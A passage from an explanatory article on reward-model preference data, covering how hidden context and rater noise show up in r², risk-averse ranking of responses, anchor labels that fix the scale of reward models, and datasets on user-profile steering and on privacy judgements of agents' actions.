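In both versions, r² was lowest when the training data mixed the two kinds of label without marking which was which. But the researchers had hidden the criterion on purpose, through the relabelling described earlier. With the original labels, models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that r² falls when someone hides an important criterion, but not how much hidden context the original dataset contains.

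A single r² is also hard to interpret, because the same value, 0.53, came from mixed criteria in the bell-curve version and from harmlessness labels alone in the categorical version. The fall in r² within each column is clearer evidence, but a developer can see it only if they already have a way to divide the data.

Slips and hidden context can produce the same r². Suppose the average scores of responses follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. In one dataset, raters apply two criteria equally often, and each response scores 1 point above its average on one criterion and 1 point below on the other. In a second dataset, raters apply a single criterion but misjudge each response by a random amount with a variance of 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, for both. If raters saw the same comparisons again with the same instructions, they would contradict themselves a third of the time in the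 second dataset and never in the first.

### Choosing responses by their worst plausible score

The spread of scores can be useful even when its cause is unknown. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried ranking responses by the first percentile of their scores instead of the mean. Suppose a response that complies with a jailbreak has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful but harmful, while a safe refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which is −3.7 for the harmful response and −0.2 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher despite its lower mean.

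The table shows how often models trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in the 187 jailbreak pairs described earlier, and how well they predicted human judgements of helpfulness.

| Reward model | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
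| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking, because both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they used averages. The bell-curve version's gain over the standard model was only nine pairs. The categorical version gained 22 pairs but still did much worse than the model trained on harmlessness labels alone.

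This caution makes sense when a wide spread indicates possible danger. When people merely differ in taste, caution favours bland responses that nobody strongly dislikes. When the spread comes from mistakes, caution penalises responses that are hard to judge, such as long technical explanations, even if they are correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models can identify contested pairs. A bell-curve model trained with the loss above had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. Also training on ties and preference strength raised these figures to 0.615 and 0.582. A model that predicted how raters would distribute their scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These models did better than the standard ones, but they still ranked a contested pair below a pair from the comparison group more than a third of the time.

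### What anchors identify

Comparisons alone do not determine the means and standard deviations in these models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

Multiplying all the scores and their spread by the same factor does not affect r², because the factor cancels. But raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so a model can add a different constant to each prompt's scores, which can change r² without changing any prediction. Suppose the mean scores have a variance of 1 within each prompt and the same average for every prompt, and the hidden spread also has a variance of 1. Then r² is 0.5. If the model adds constants with a variance of 2 across prompts, the variance of the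 means rises to 3 and r² to 0.75, although the model fits the comparisons equally well. The figures of 0.89 and 0.53 therefore depend partly on which constants training happened to produce.

Fang and colleagues add two labels, called anchors, to individual responses. Each records whether a response is above a fixed standard, one low ($\tau_1$) and one high ($\tau_2$). If a response passes them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, its standard deviation *s* and mean *r* are

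$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

Suppose the standards are −1 and 1. A response that passes the low standard 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes them 69% and 31% of the time, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Because the standards are the same for every prompt, anchors also fix the constants that comparisons do not determine.

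But a developer can't tell from these two percentages where the spread comes from. Either lasting differences between people or inconsistency in everyone's ratings could produce them, so the developer would still need repeat ratings.

In the experiments, the anchors came from a separate reward model or a language-model judge instead of people. The model or judge scored each response, and the researchers converted that score into the two labels. The proof assumes that anchors and comparisons reflect the same varying opinions, but a single automatic score contains no human disagreement. The spread that a model learns from these anchors may partly reflect how the automatic scores vary among similar responses.

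Anchors improved the reward models. With a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, the best anchored version scored 82.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 73.2% for a bell-curve model without anchors. On a second test, PPE-P, one of the anchored versions scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the judgements of a strong outside scorer, which only the anchored models had, rather than from a better estimate of the spread.

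### Giving the model the missing context

If hidden context causes disagreement, a model that receives the context should predict people's answers better. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use such context. Its 288 artificial users combined 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in the values they expressed, their style or both. A fixed rule determined which response each user preferred.

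Without information about the user, the best model chose correctly 42% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style, it chose correctly about 75% of the time. When the researchers supplied only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, partly because they had kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given those statements.

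The gap between 75% and 99% shows that this test can overestimate noise. The artificial users never made mistakes, and the full profile contained everything needed to predict their choices. A developer who blamed all the remaining errors on the users would have estimated a noise rate of 25%, when the real rate was zero. The models had trouble picking out the relevant statements. They also tended to follow style when style and values conflicted, so a developer who supplied information about values might see little improvement and wrongly conclude that values did not matter.

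Simulated users cannot show how much of real people's disagreement comes from missing context. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on diverse preferences, including a 2024 method by Pitis and colleagues that supplies extra context, also relied on simulated disagreement.

A test on real raters would need a control for irrelevant context. The developer could train one model with each rater's own profile and another with profiles shuffled among the raters. Suppose accuracy is 65% with no profile, 66% with a shuffled one and 73% with the right one. Most of the improvement then comes from the information about the rater rather than from extra text or training. Even with the right profile, accuracy would stay below 100% because raters make mistakes, as in the three-day test.

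### Judgements of agents' actions

Most preference datasets concern chatbot responses, but *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) covers how agents handle private information. Its dataset contains 3,516 judgements from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of actions, such as two versions of an email an agent might send. Raters marked whether each version leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better one, and explained why in writing. Language models generated the scenarios, so the judgements are not records of users approving a deployed agent's actions.

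Two raters agreed on which action was better 78.1% of the time. This probably overstates how much people would agree about an agent's ordinary work, because the researchers kept only pairs in which three language models all found a leak in at least one version and most of the models agreed on which version was better. The researchers also reviewed and dropped judgements that raters had marked "unsure", so a developer can't use the data to estimate how often people have no preference.

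Agreement on omissions was 75.8%, which is close to chance. Raters marked only 16.5% of actions as omitting something, and two raters marking that share at random would agree 72.4% of the time. These figures imply that when one rater reported an omission, a second rater reported it too only about 27% of the time. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low chance-corrected agreement mostly to the rarity of omissions. They also mention that raters saw only a short story, the user's instruction and the two actions, without the agent's memories or the searches it had made. Here too, the overseers lacked information, so they could notice an omission mainly when the other version included the missing detail.

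After submitting their answers, raters saw an automatic summary of what each version contained and could change their minds, which comes close to a second judgement. Comparing the answers before and after would show how often raters had overlooked something. It would not measure occasion noise, because raters had just given their first answers and now had new information.

The written reasons could help a developer find features that a model lacks, such as the fact that the recipient is the user's manager. But a model should not be given a rater's reason when it predicts that rater's choice, because a reason like "The second email reveals her diagnosis" gives the choice away, even if the rater misread the email. A fairer test would check whether reasons from some raters improve predictions of other raters' choices in new scenarios. Tamber and colleagues found that language-model judges became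 more reliable when they were given human judgements of other actions in the same scenario. Those judgements included labels and preferences as well as reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed.

Approval logs from deployed agents could be an easy source of repeated judgments from the same user, since an agent may ask many times for permission to run the same command. The logs would have to record the circumstances as well as the command. A user who lets an agent delete temporary files in one folder but not in another has not contradicted themselves if the second folder contains unsaved work.
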